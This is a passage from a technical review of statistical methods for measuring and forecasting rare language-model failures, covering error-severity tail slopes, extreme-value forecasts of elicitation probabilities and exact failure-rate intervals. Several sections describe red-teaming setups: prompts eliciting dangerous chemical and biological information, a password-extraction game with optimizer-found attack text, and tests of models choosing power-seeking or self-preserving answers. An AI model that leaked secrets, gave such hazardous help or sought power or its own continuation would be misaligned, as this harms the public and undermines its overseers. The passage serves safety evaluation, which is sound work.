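Wang sets the start of the tail separately for each model, using a version of the minimum-distance rule described earlier. The tail starts at 3.0 for six models, 2.5 for ten, 2.0 for three and 0.5 for two. Since 0.5 is the lowest possible error score, the tails of those last two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-2-27B, contain all their errors.

The slopes follow the thresholds closely. The two models with the lowest threshold have the two smallest slopes, 0.60 and 0.63, and all six models with the highest threshold are among the seven largest. Exactly 31 pairs in the published table of slopes, intervals and error rates meet Wang's two conditions, and they divide as follows.

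| Thresholds of the two models | Pairs with non-overlapping intervals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and a higher one | 19 |
| 2.5 and 3.0 | 8 |
| 2.0 and 3.0 | 1 |
| 2.5 for both | 3 |

Only the last three pairs have the same threshold. All three involve Llama-4-Maverick, whose slope was estimated from 107 errors, and in one of them the intervals are just 0.004 apart. The table contains 119 matched pairs. The intervals fail to overlap in 28 of the 75 pairs with different thresholds (37%), but in only three of the 44 with the same threshold (7%).

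Part of the reason is that the scale ends at 4. Suppose a model makes equally many errors at every severity level. The average score at or above a threshold is then halfway between that threshold and 4, so raising the threshold reduces the average excess over it and increases b. The first row of the table below shows the result. The other rows assume that errors become rarer by a constant factor at each half step up to 4, as in the Gutenberg–Richter law.

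| True slope | Estimated b, threshold 0.5 | Estimated b, threshold 2.5 | Estimated b, threshold 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Two models with identical errors can thus have quite different slopes. Seismologists know both of these biases. Marzocchi and colleagues found that the formula can overestimate b considerably when the scale ends two units or less above the threshold, as it does for 19 of the 21 models. They also found that the formula underestimates b when the scoring steps are 0.2 or wider, and Wang's steps are 0.5. Geffers and colleagues found that estimating b from about 200 events leaves an error of around 0.1 even when the law holds, and eleven of Wang's models have fewer than 200 events.

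The ceiling explains only part of the difference between DeepSeek-V3.2's slope of 0.60 and the slopes near 1 of most other models. The rest presumably arises because the number of errors falls faster at high severity than at low severity, which any model could show if its slope were measured in both ranges.

Wang provides a direct test by comparing 11 pairs of related models, this time with the same threshold for both models in each pair. Three of those pairs are among the 31.

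- DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2 have slopes of 0.94 and 0.60 in the main table. At a shared threshold they differ by 0.006 (p = 0.87).
- Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-27B have slopes of 0.63 and 0.99. At a shared threshold they differ by 0.04 (p = 0.50).
- Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B have slopes of 1.15 and 0.95, so the smaller model appears to have the lighter tail. At a shared threshold the difference is significant, but the smaller model has the heavier tail, with a slope lower by 0.53.

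None of the three differences survives in the form in which the main count includes it.

The paper's leading example is no stronger. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both err on about 59% of questions, but DeepSeek's slope is 0.655 and Ministral's is 1.122. Wang also publishes the rate of errors at or above each severity level for the first 4,000 questions, and these rates reproduce Ministral's slope if its tail starts at 2.5. Starting DeepSeek's tail there too raises its slope to 0.93 and shrinks the gap between the models from 0.47 to 0.19, which is about 1.5 standard errors. Each model had 17 errors at severity 3.0 or above in roughly 3,990 answers. At 2.5 or above, DeepSeek had 44 errors and Ministral had 73, even though DeepSeek supposedly has the heavier tail.

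### One judge or two

Each answer was meant to be scored by two judges from a rotating pool that never included the model under test. Wang averaged the two scores if they were within one point of each other, and otherwise took the median of those two scores and a third judge's. The judges often disagreed. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers, was 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two.

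The judges also overstated severity. A human expert audited 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. The proportion ranged from 15% to 55% across models, but with 20 answers per model, chance alone would produce a range about that wide. The audit therefore can't establish whether the judges were harsher on some models than on others.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that the second judge often failed to return a score, especially for small models. Of the first 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 have two scores. Judges tend to give whole numbers, so an average of two scores often falls on a half step, but a single score rarely does. In the published rates for five small models (Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and EuroLLM-9B), scores of 2.0 were 5 to 53 times as common as scores of 1.5. For the other 16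 models, the two were about equally common or 1.5 was more common. The judges were in effect scoring the two groups on different scales, and the threshold rule chose 3.0 for all five small models.

The results depend heavily on the half steps, so they change with how the scores are combined. On the first 4,000 questions, where the standard method gave 30 pairs, Wang found 7 using only the first judge's scores, 27 using only the second's, 27 using the higher of the two, and 58 using the lower. Simulating extra judge noise raised the typical count to 58, with a 95% range of 30 to 84. Noise should blur real differences, so some of the added pairs probably come from thresholds that shift with the noise.

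Coarser scales have an even larger effect. Wang required the ranking of models by b to correlate at least 0.85 with the original ranking after the nine severity levels were merged into fewer. The correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Wang reports the failure and advises using the full scale. But human and machine scorers both used the half-point levels less often than the whole-point ones, so the ranking relies on the distinctions that scorers make least often.

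Other robustness checks came out better. Leaving out one subject area at a time gave between 25 and 41 pairs, and requiring as many as 200 errors in each tail still left 10 pairs among nine models. However, neither check tests the effect of the thresholds, because each model kept its own, and a model with the lowest threshold always has plenty of errors in its "tail".

### The human-consensus scores

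The larger count of 85 pairs would resolve many of these objections if people had scored the answers. In the paper's one substantial human study, three expert raters scored 519 answers from 15 of the models without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had scored them. The raters agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 for the average of the three. Across the 15 models, the slopes from human scores and from judge scores had a rank correlation of 0.89.

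That study can't have produced the 85 pairs. It had about 35 answers per model, and with that many, Wang's own formula gives a standard error of at least 0.18 for a slope near 1. For two 95% intervals that wide not to overlap, the slopes must differ by more than about 0.72, but the human slopes all lie between 0.72 and 1.27, so they differ by at most 0.55. Fifteen models also make only 105 pairs, many of which would not match in error rate.

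Wang describes a human-consensus scoring of 186,521 answers as more precise and refers to an appendix for it. That appendix compares judge-scored results for 4,000 and 10,000 questions. It gives no information on who rated the answers, how many people rated each one or how they reached a consensus, and it contains no slopes from human-consensus scores. One person spending a minute on each answer would need about 3,100 hours. The only worked example for the human-consensus result uses DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, and its slopes of 0.655 and 1.122 are identical to the judge-scored slopes in the table for the first 4,000 questions.

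The 85 pairs may still have a basis that *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) omits. The preprint record lists only a PDF, but the paper says the human ratings and code are available separately. Until someone traces the 85 pairs to documented ratings, the 31 pairs are the result to assess.

### Model size and the upper tail

Wang also reports that larger models have heavier tails. Among the 14 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token), b had a rank correlation of −0.56 with size. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, but the correct value for 14 models should be about 0.04. A p-value of 0.006 fits the correlation of −0.69 from the first 4,000 questions. The correlation of −0.56 also shrank to −0.20 and was no longer significant after Wang adjusted for error rate.

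The direction of the correlation depends on the threshold. The correlation was +0.84 when every model's tail started at 1.5 and +0.79 when every tail started at 0.5. On both measures, larger models have lighter tails.

Wang replies that both results are real. The estimates at low thresholds reflect the bulk of the errors, and those at model-specific thresholds reflect the upper tail. Larger models could make fewer small slips but have a larger share of fabrications among their remaining errors. This is mathematically possible, since a distribution can be steep at low levels and shallow at high ones. Wang also has some independent evidence, because the mix of causes that the human raters assigned to errors differed between small and large models. Failures to recall a fact made up 45% of the errors of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, while fabrications made up 29% of the errors of models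 with 24 billion or more. Fabrications were also more common among severe errors, although the scoring guide partly ensures this by reserving scores of 3.5 and 4.0 for fabrications.

If larger models have heavier upper tails, as the reply implies, the correlation should be negative when every tail starts at the same high level. The published rates for the first 4,000 questions give a correlation of about +0.7 at a threshold of 2.5 and +0.3 at 3.0. The missing second judge distorts both values, but the correlation at 2.5 is still about +0.1 without the five small models. The model-specific rule gives a negative correlation largely because it assigned the lowest threshold, and so a small slope, to two of the largest dense models, Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B. Errors of 3.0 or above also made up 5% to 16% of all errors for the five small models and less than 2% for the nine larger ones, the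 opposite of what the reply implies.

Wang repeated the main comparison with common thresholds too.

| Threshold for every model | Pairs with non-overlapping intervals |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 |
| 2.0 | 38 |
| 2.5 | 27 |
| 3.0 | 2 (20 models) |

These counts are the best evidence for a difference in slope, because they compare every model over the same range and the ceiling affects each one in the same way, but they are still hard to interpret. At 2.5, the five small models have slopes of 0.60 to 0.64 on the first 4,000 questions, and the other 16 have slopes between 0.85 and 1.14. A scorer that rarely gives 2.5 but often gives 3.0 would produce that gap by itself. In the full table, 23 matched pairs include one of the five small models and one of the others, which could account for most of the 27. At 3.0, where the tail contains only the most serious errors, there is almost no evidence left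 of a difference in slope.

Even a real difference at a common threshold would be a difference in scale, not in tail shape (ξ). Since b is calculated from the average score above the threshold, an evaluator could report that average directly, without assuming an exponential tail.

Wang proves that two models can have the same error rate and any two slopes, by fixing the share of correct answers and then choosing how to distribute the errors. The proof is correct, but it shows only that such models could exist, not that real models differ in this way. Wang also calculates that a model's identity carries 1.56 bits of information about the slope b once the error rate is known. But each model has exactly one estimated slope, so its identity determines that estimate, and the figure would be positive even if the estimates differed only by random variation.

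### A forecast that failed

Wang tested whether the slope b can predict severe errors. Wang fitted b to each model's errors on the two easiest tiers of questions, then extrapolated the line to predict how many errors of 3.0 or above the model would make on the two hardest tiers. Wang had specified in advance that the predicted and observed counts should have a rank correlation of at least 0.75, and that at least 65% of the predictions should be within a factor of 1.5 of the observed count.

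The correlation was 0.44, and only four of the 21 predictions (19%) were within a factor of 1.5. The other 17 were too low. At a severity of 2.5 or above, the correlation rose to 0.64, but only one prediction was within that factor.

Wang concludes that hard questions increase errors at every severity level without changing the slope, because the average slope b was 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones. Individual models' slopes changed much more than this average. The difference between a model's two slopes had a standard deviation of 0.22, larger than the standard deviation of about 0.17 among the slopes of the 21 models in the main table, although sampling error accounts for part of both figures. An evaluator who used the easy questions to judge safety on the hard ones would have underestimated severe errors for most models.

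### Counting severe errors instead

The strongest result in the paper comes from comparing counts, which requires no slope, fitted curve or separate threshold for each model. For each matched pair, Wang used Fisher's exact test to compare how many of each model's answers scored 3.0 or above. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both models had the same underlying rate. After a correction for multiple comparisons that limited the expected share of false findings to 5%, 58 pairs differed significantly at the 3.0 cutoff and 76 at a cutoff of 2.5.

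The missing second judge can't explain all 58 differences. Only 27 matched pairs involve any of the five small models, so at least 31 of the differences are between other models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B have error rates within 2 percentage points of each other, but on the first 4,000 questions, Llama had 39 answers at 3.0 or above and Qwen had 13.

The claim about tail mass still holds after these checks. Models with similar error rates can receive severe scores at quite different rates, and a benchmark that reports only the error rate will miss this. The evidence doesn't support the claim about tail shape, because it doesn't show that the models' tails thin out at different speeds. It also doesn't show that b adds information beyond the mean severity, because Wang matched the models only on how often they erred, while Zhou's first two gates require similar means and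 TVaRs.

The surviving claim is about the judges' scores, not the actual severity of the errors. The reported figures imply that, in a pilot with 100 answers, the judges scored nine at 3.0 or above and a human expert agreed on two of them. The judges missed no severe errors in that pilot, but there were only two to find, so this is weak evidence that they rarely miss them. Fisher's test also does not account for judges that exaggerate severity more for one model than for another. Human raters could check for this by scoring only the answers that the judges scored at 3.0 or above, which the published rates suggest are about 2,000 of the nearly 200,000.

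## Forecasting deployment failures from a fitted tail

An evaluator who has fitted a GPD can use it to forecast outputs too rare to appear in the test set. If a share p₀ of outputs exceeds the threshold u, the level that a smaller share p exceeds is

u + (σ/ξ) × [(p₀/p)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ × log(p₀/p) when ξ = 0. The table gives the distance of this level above the threshold, in units of σ, when the threshold marks the worst 5% of outputs.

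| Target | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output in 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| One in a million | 4.4 | 10.8 | 38.5 |
| One in a billion | 4.9 | 17.7 | 168 |

A 500-prompt test set provides 25 exceedances at this threshold, so the standard error of ξ is 0.2 when ξ is near zero. An error of that size could easily put the one-in-a-million level at 4.4σ or 38.5σ when the right answer is 10.8σ. Errors in σ offset a little of this. When the estimate of ξ is 0.2 too high, the estimate of σ is typically about 20% too low, which turns 38.5σ into 31σ. When the estimate of ξ is 0.2 too low, the estimate of σ is typically about 20% too high, which turns 4.4σ into 5.3σ.

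Forecasts of how often outputs pass a fixed severity level are even more sensitive to ξ. At a level 10.8σ above the threshold, the forecast is one output in a million with ξ = 0 and 158 in a million with ξ = 0.2. With ξ = −0.2 it is zero, because the tail ends 5σ above the threshold. A large test set narrows this range but still leaves it wide. With 1,500 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is 0.026, and the forecast rises from 0.15 to 3.6 outputs per million as ξ goes from one standard error below zero to one above.

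### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this problem by not estimating ξ. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They wanted to predict how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment would be from a much smaller test in which nothing had gone wrong.

Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a sampled output shows the behavior being tested. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, p is 0.001. A single output would almost certainly be a refusal, so it would not reveal this small chance of compliance. The forecast takes five steps.

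1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit. It is −2.63 for a p of one in a million, 0.37 for 0.5 and 2.25 for 0.9.
3. Take the ten highest scores and use their ranks to estimate the share of all prompts that score at least as high as each.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
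5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment prompts. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

A straight line on this scale means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10^(−6) and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^(−3). The exponent has halved, so the line predicts a p of 10^(−1.5), or 0.03, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, 0.18 for the riskiest of 100,000, and 0.42 for the riskiest of a million. The forecast is therefore that a large deployment will include a prompt that works almost half the time, even though no test prompt worked more than about once in 1,000 attempts.

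### A shape fixed at zero

When the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line, the tail is exponential. The method therefore sets ξ to zero and estimates only the tail's position and its scale, σ = −1/a.

With ten scores, there is a good case for fixing ξ at zero. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should then lie about 6.9σ above the tenth-highest score in a test of 1,000. If ξ is in fact zero, the main error comes from σ, which the evaluator can estimate to within about a third. If the evaluator also estimates ξ, its standard error is about 0.32, and varying ξ by one standard error on either side of zero gives distances from 2.8σ to 25σ.

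The assumption is also reasonable for prompts that work almost every time. When p is near 1, ψ is almost equal to both −log(1 − p) and the log-odds. The tail of ψ is then usually exponential in the limit, as it is for Zhou's log-odds scores.

Jones and colleagues give a different reason, an analogy with the scaling laws of language model training. The logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of training compute rises, and they suggest that searching through more prompts resembles more training. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't establish it. They suggest testing other tail shapes in future work.

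The line fails if the probabilities have a ceiling well below 1. If no prompt can raise p above 0.01, then ψ can't exceed −1.53, its limiting ξ is normally negative, and the forecasts in the example are too high from 10,000 prompts onwards. Such a ceiling is likely if p is the probability of one exact sentence, because a model that reveals the information can word it in many ways.

Even without a ceiling, the ten highest scores may lie far below the region where the limiting argument applies. The example forecasts a p of 0.18 for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. With the same σ at the tenth-highest score, that p would be about 0.01 if ξ were −0.2 over the range of the example, and 0.86 if ξ were 0.2.

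### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful to write 100,000 prompts requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured the probability p that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each would answer with one particular sentence. Using 100 to 1,000 of the prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which amounts to a lognormal distribution for −log p.

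| Result | Line through the top ten | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in the highest p, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of the highest p that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Mean error in the share of prompts above a fixed p, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean error in the chance of at least one such output, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line forecast better than the lognormal on every measure, by the widest margin for the share of prompts above a fixed p. The lognormal's forecasts of the highest p were only moderately worse, but as in the GPD example, a small error in a high quantile becomes a large error in how often p exceeds a fixed level.

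A mean error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The mean error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the lognormal error hardly changed.

These errors average less than 0.02 in absolute terms because the model was very unlikely to produce one exact sentence. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that came closer to what an evaluator would want to know. They sampled at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in the answer. The mean error was 0.17 in probability and also 0.17 in powers of ten. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

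They also forecast whether changes to a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability had a mean error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal. When no test prompt had a probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

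Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten scores depend heavily on which prompts are in the test, and that a small test may not reach the part of the tail that matters. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, although real attackers adapt. Their deployments were at most three powers of ten larger than their tests, and they argue that forecasting for billions of prompts needs only "slightly more extrapolation". This is optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating over six powers of ten, and a tail that looks straight over the first three can bend over the next three.

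### A failure on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same forecast to WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others for Qwen3-0.6B. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

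Their analysis splits the forecast error into random error, error from the curvature of the tail, and error from kinds of prompts missing from the test.

Even if the tail is exactly exponential, forecasts still have random error, and they are too high on average. The plot that Jones and colleagues published matches a formula that assigns the i-th highest of m scores a share of i/(m + 1). That is the correct average share, but the line is fitted to the logarithm of the share, whose average is lower than the logarithm of the average share, especially for the highest score. The top scores are therefore typically rarer than the formula implies, and the fitted line climbs too fast. With ten scores, the average forecast is too high by 0.8σ when the deployment is ten times the size of the test, 1.5σ at 100 times and 2.3σ at 1,000 times. This fits the original results, in which about two-thirds of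 the main forecasts were too high. In a separate experiment on automated attacks, the overestimate also grew with the length of the forecast.

Another formula, (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12), removes most of this bias, but the scatter is harder to reduce. For a deployment about 20 times the size of the test, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate a lower limit on the mean squared error of any forecast that shifts and rescales with the ten highest scores. This limit corresponds to a typical error of about 2.3σ, part of which comes from chance in the deployment itself. In the earlier example, the forecast for 20,000 prompts is 0.06, and an error of that size in either direction gives a range from 0.004 to 0.24.

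Curvature is the error from fixing ξ at zero. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the scores climb faster than the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

Missing kinds of prompt are the hardest problem, because the scores contain no trace of them. If a kind of prompt makes up a share r of all prompts, the chance that a test of m prompts has none and a deployment of n has at least one is

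(1 − r)^m × [1 − (1 − r)^n].

A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing a kind of prompt that occurs once in 10,000. A deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten such prompts, and if they are much riskier than the rest, the forecast will be far too low. Estimating ξ instead of fixing it would not help, since the fit would still describe only the common prompts. Random error usually biases forecasts upward, so the consistently low WildChat forecasts probably come from curvature, missing kinds of prompt, or both.

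### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum kept the forecasting method and trained models to make its forecasts more accurate. At each training step, they split a set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, fitted the line to the test set, and measured its squared errors on the highest deployment scores. They then adjusted the model to reduce those errors.

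A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run with no safeguard and a fixed split, the squared error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

The first test of the method used a game in which Qwen3-0.6B receives a password in its system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it. Each password had 935 extraction attempts, split into 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts. Three of the 935 contained attack text found by an optimizer, so the test set had none of them about 87% of the time. Training with the method on 33 passwords reduced the squared forecast error on seven new ones by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast each reduced it by a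 factor of less than six. In a second setting, where an agent crosses a grid with rare traps, the method reduced the error 14-fold, while simply training the agent to earn more reward reduced it 15-fold.

Most of the gain in the password game may come from shrinking the tail. Every source of error except missing prompt types is proportional to σ, so moving the scores closer together improves the forecast even if the tail stays just as curved. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in a harder version of the game by rescaling the trained model's scores to roughly their original spread. The squared error was then about five times that of the untrained model. A developer who deploys the trained model still benefits from the better forecast, but the tail is no closer to a straight line.

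A gentler version limited increases in risk and changes in spread. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder game and 3.2 on WildChat, and most of that gain remained after the same adjustment. A 3.2-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 1.8 times smaller. This is useful but modest, since the initial error was more than an order of magnitude.

Training a model against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. They trained no model larger than eight billion parameters, and tested only on new prompts of the same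 kinds as the training prompts. The method requires risk scores for many deployment-sized sets during training, so it would be useful mainly to a developer who needs repeated forecasts from small tests.

### Forecasting without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, but they fit no curve. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most t, then the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds t is

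1 − F(t)^n.

They estimated F directly from the test prompts. They used 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 prompts, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt by importance sampling. They randomly assigned 30% of the prompts to the test set and forecast the worst case in the other 70%. The forecast and observed curves lie close together.

The test was easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, so the forecast hardly had to go beyond the data. If the individual rewordings were split at random, as the paper's description suggests, almost every request also had rewordings in both sets. In that case, the result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts for new requests. New wordings do matter, since for one request the most harmful of the 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability for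 the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19.

The observed shares can't describe prompts riskier than any in the test. Above the highest test score, the estimate of F is 1 and the forecast risk is zero. Yet if test and deployment prompts come from the same source, the riskiest prompt overall is in the deployment with probability n/(n + m), whatever the shape of the tail. For a test of m = 1,000 prompts and a deployment of n = 100,000, that is 99%. An evaluator can then be almost sure that deployment will include a riskier prompt than any in the test, but needs an assumption about the tail to estimate how much riskier.

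### Testing a forecast

An evaluator can test such an assumption by forecasting something already measured. For example, an evaluator with 10,000 scored prompts could fit the line to 100 of them, forecast the score of the riskiest prompt among the other 9,900, and compare the forecast with the actual score. If the forecast is close, the evaluator can then use all 10,000 to forecast the score of the riskiest prompt in a million. Both forecasts extrapolate about a hundredfold, but the test can't reveal a bend in the tail beyond about one prompt in 10,000.

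The same held-out sample can check shorter forecasts too. As Schwarzer and Niekum note, the j-th highest of N scores is about as rare as the highest of N/j, so the tenth-highest of 9,900 scores can check the forecast for 990 prompts. If the error grows steadily with the length of the forecast, the evaluator should expect it to keep growing.

One split isn't enough to test a forecast, because the error on any one split may be unusual. For one password that Schwarzer and Niekum plotted, the untrained model's forecast was too low by 10.1 powers of ten. That error was larger than in 199 of 200 random splits of the same prompts, where the typical error was 5.3 powers of ten. Repeating the split reduces the influence of luck, but it can't test the forecast on kinds of prompt missing from the whole collection. Rewordings of one request should stay on the same side of each split, or the test will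 be too easy.

The evaluator should report underestimates separately, with their frequency and size. A mean error counts a forecast ten times too high the same as one ten times too low, but only the second gives a developer false confidence. The evaluator can also use the splits to find how much to add to the forecast ψ so that it would have been at least as high as the true maximum in 95% of them, then add that amount to the final forecast as a safety margin. These splits should have the same ratio of deployment to test size as the final forecast, because errors grow with that ratio.

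Varying the number of fitted scores helps to separate random error from curvature. For a hundredfold forecast on an exponential tail, uncertainty in σ adds an error of about 2.2σ with ten scores but 1.2σ with 50. The extra scores can add bias, as a lower threshold can, so a forecast that drifts steadily between ten, 20 and 50 scores suggests that a straight line is the wrong model. Refitting with a GPD and a free ξ shows how much the forecast depends on fixing ξ at zero.

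When the probabilities are estimated by repeated sampling, the highest estimates are partly due to luck. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a true p of 0.01 and the evaluator samples each 100 times. The ten highest estimates will typically be between 0.04 and 0.06, and extrapolating a line through them will give a tail that doesn't exist. The evaluator can remove most of this error by drawing new outputs for the top-ranked prompts and estimating p from the new outputs alone.

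A back-test on one collection of prompts can't show that deployment prompts will resemble them. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, and the untrained model's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Wang's extrapolation from easy questions to hard ones also crossed from one population of prompts to another, and it was too low for most models. Close agreement on average isn't enough either, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

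A forecast should therefore state which prompts it covers and when the evaluator collected them. Jones and colleagues suggest running their method on live traffic, which would let a developer update the forecast as usage changes. That would reduce the mismatch for ordinary users, but an attacker could still switch to a new kind of prompt after the latest update.

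## Measuring rare failures without estimating tail shape

Evaluators can support many claims about rare failures without estimating ξ or making a forecast. To measure how often a model's outputs exceed a fixed severity level, they only need to count the outputs that do. This count requires no fitted curve and doesn't depend on the scoring scale.

### Exact intervals for a failure rate

Suppose 10 of 10,000 independent outputs score above the level, a rate of one in 1,000. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate runs from 0.48 to 1.84 per 1,000. Its lower end is the rate at which 10 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 10 or fewer would. The interval is calculated from the binomial distribution, so it doesn't rely on a normal approximation. Over repeated samples of any size, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate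 at least 95% of the time.

If n outputs contain no failures, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. A model with failure rate p produces n clean outputs with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n. With 30,000 clean outputs, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. At 95% confidence, the misgrading rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

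The 3 in 3/n depends on the confidence level. A two-sided 99% interval raises the limit to 5.3/n, so *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 5.3 in a million after a million trials without a failure. If the scorer catches only 90% of failures, the limit should be divided by 0.9.

The bound also assumes independent trials. Suppose an evaluator samples 300 prompts 100 times each and finds no failures. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, the 30,000 outputs contain only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate for new prompts is 1% rather than 0.01%.

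Even a model that meets the target can fail such a test. To show that a rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs three million clean outputs. A model with a true rate of one in three million would pass only 37% of the time.

Estimating a rate takes far more data than bounding it. The standard error, as a fraction of the rate, is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures. If one output in 100,000 fails, that takes about ten million outputs.

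### Exact tests between two models

Fisher's exact test, which Wang used to compare counts of severe errors, is easy to approximate when failures are rare. If two models have the same failure rate and equally many outputs, each failure is equally likely to come from either model, so the p-value hardly depends on the number of outputs. If one model fails six times and the other never fails, the two-sided p-value is about 2 × (1/2)^6, or 0.031. With five failures instead of six, it is about 0.063.

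When both models answer the same prompts once each, a paired test such as McNemar's exact test can be more sensitive. Suppose both models fail on the same five prompts and model A also fails on six others. Fisher's test compares 11 failures with 5 and gives a p-value of 0.21. McNemar's test uses only the prompts where the models differ, so it compares six failures with none and gives a p-value of 0.031.

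Detecting a twofold difference in failure rates between two models with 80% power takes roughly 70 failures in total. If the true rates are one and two in 10,000, that requires about 230,000 outputs from each model.

### When a few scores dominate TVaR

A count treats an output just above the severity level the same as one far above it. If two models each have 100 of 1,000 outputs above 5, but those outputs average 6 for one model and 8 for the other, the counts are equal and only TVaR 0.9 differs.

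The precision of TVaR depends on how widely the worst scores vary. If the worst tenth of outputs exceeds the threshold by an average of m, with variance v, the variance of the estimated TVaR 0.9 is about

(v + 0.9m²)/n_exc.

For model A in the opening example, m and v are both 1, so 100 exceedances give a standard error of 0.14. Model B has the same m, but its v is infinite. On average, the largest of its 100 exceedances provides about a sixth of the total excess. In about one test set in ten, at least one output scores more than 30 points above the threshold and raises the estimated TVaR by at least 0.3 on its own. Most of the other test sets give an estimate below the true value of 6.

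When ξ is between 0.5 and 1, the typical error shrinks slowly with the number of outputs n, in proportion to n^(ξ − 1). At ξ = 0.75, an evaluator needs 16 times as many outputs to halve the error.

An upper limit on the scores makes the variance finite but doesn't prevent a few scores from dominating. In Zhou's 2,000-prompt pilot, the 200 completions in the worst tenth had an average toxicity score of 0.0206, so their scores summed to about 4.1. A single completion with a score near 1 would account for almost a quarter of that sum. An evaluator who reports TVaR should therefore also report how much of the sum comes from the largest few scores and how many outputs score above a fixed high threshold.

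### Sampling where failures are more likely

Importance sampling reduces the cost of measuring a rare failure by drawing outputs from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are more common. Each output x then receives a weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the model of interest (the target) and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate from n proposal outputs is

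P̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(x_i) h(x_i).

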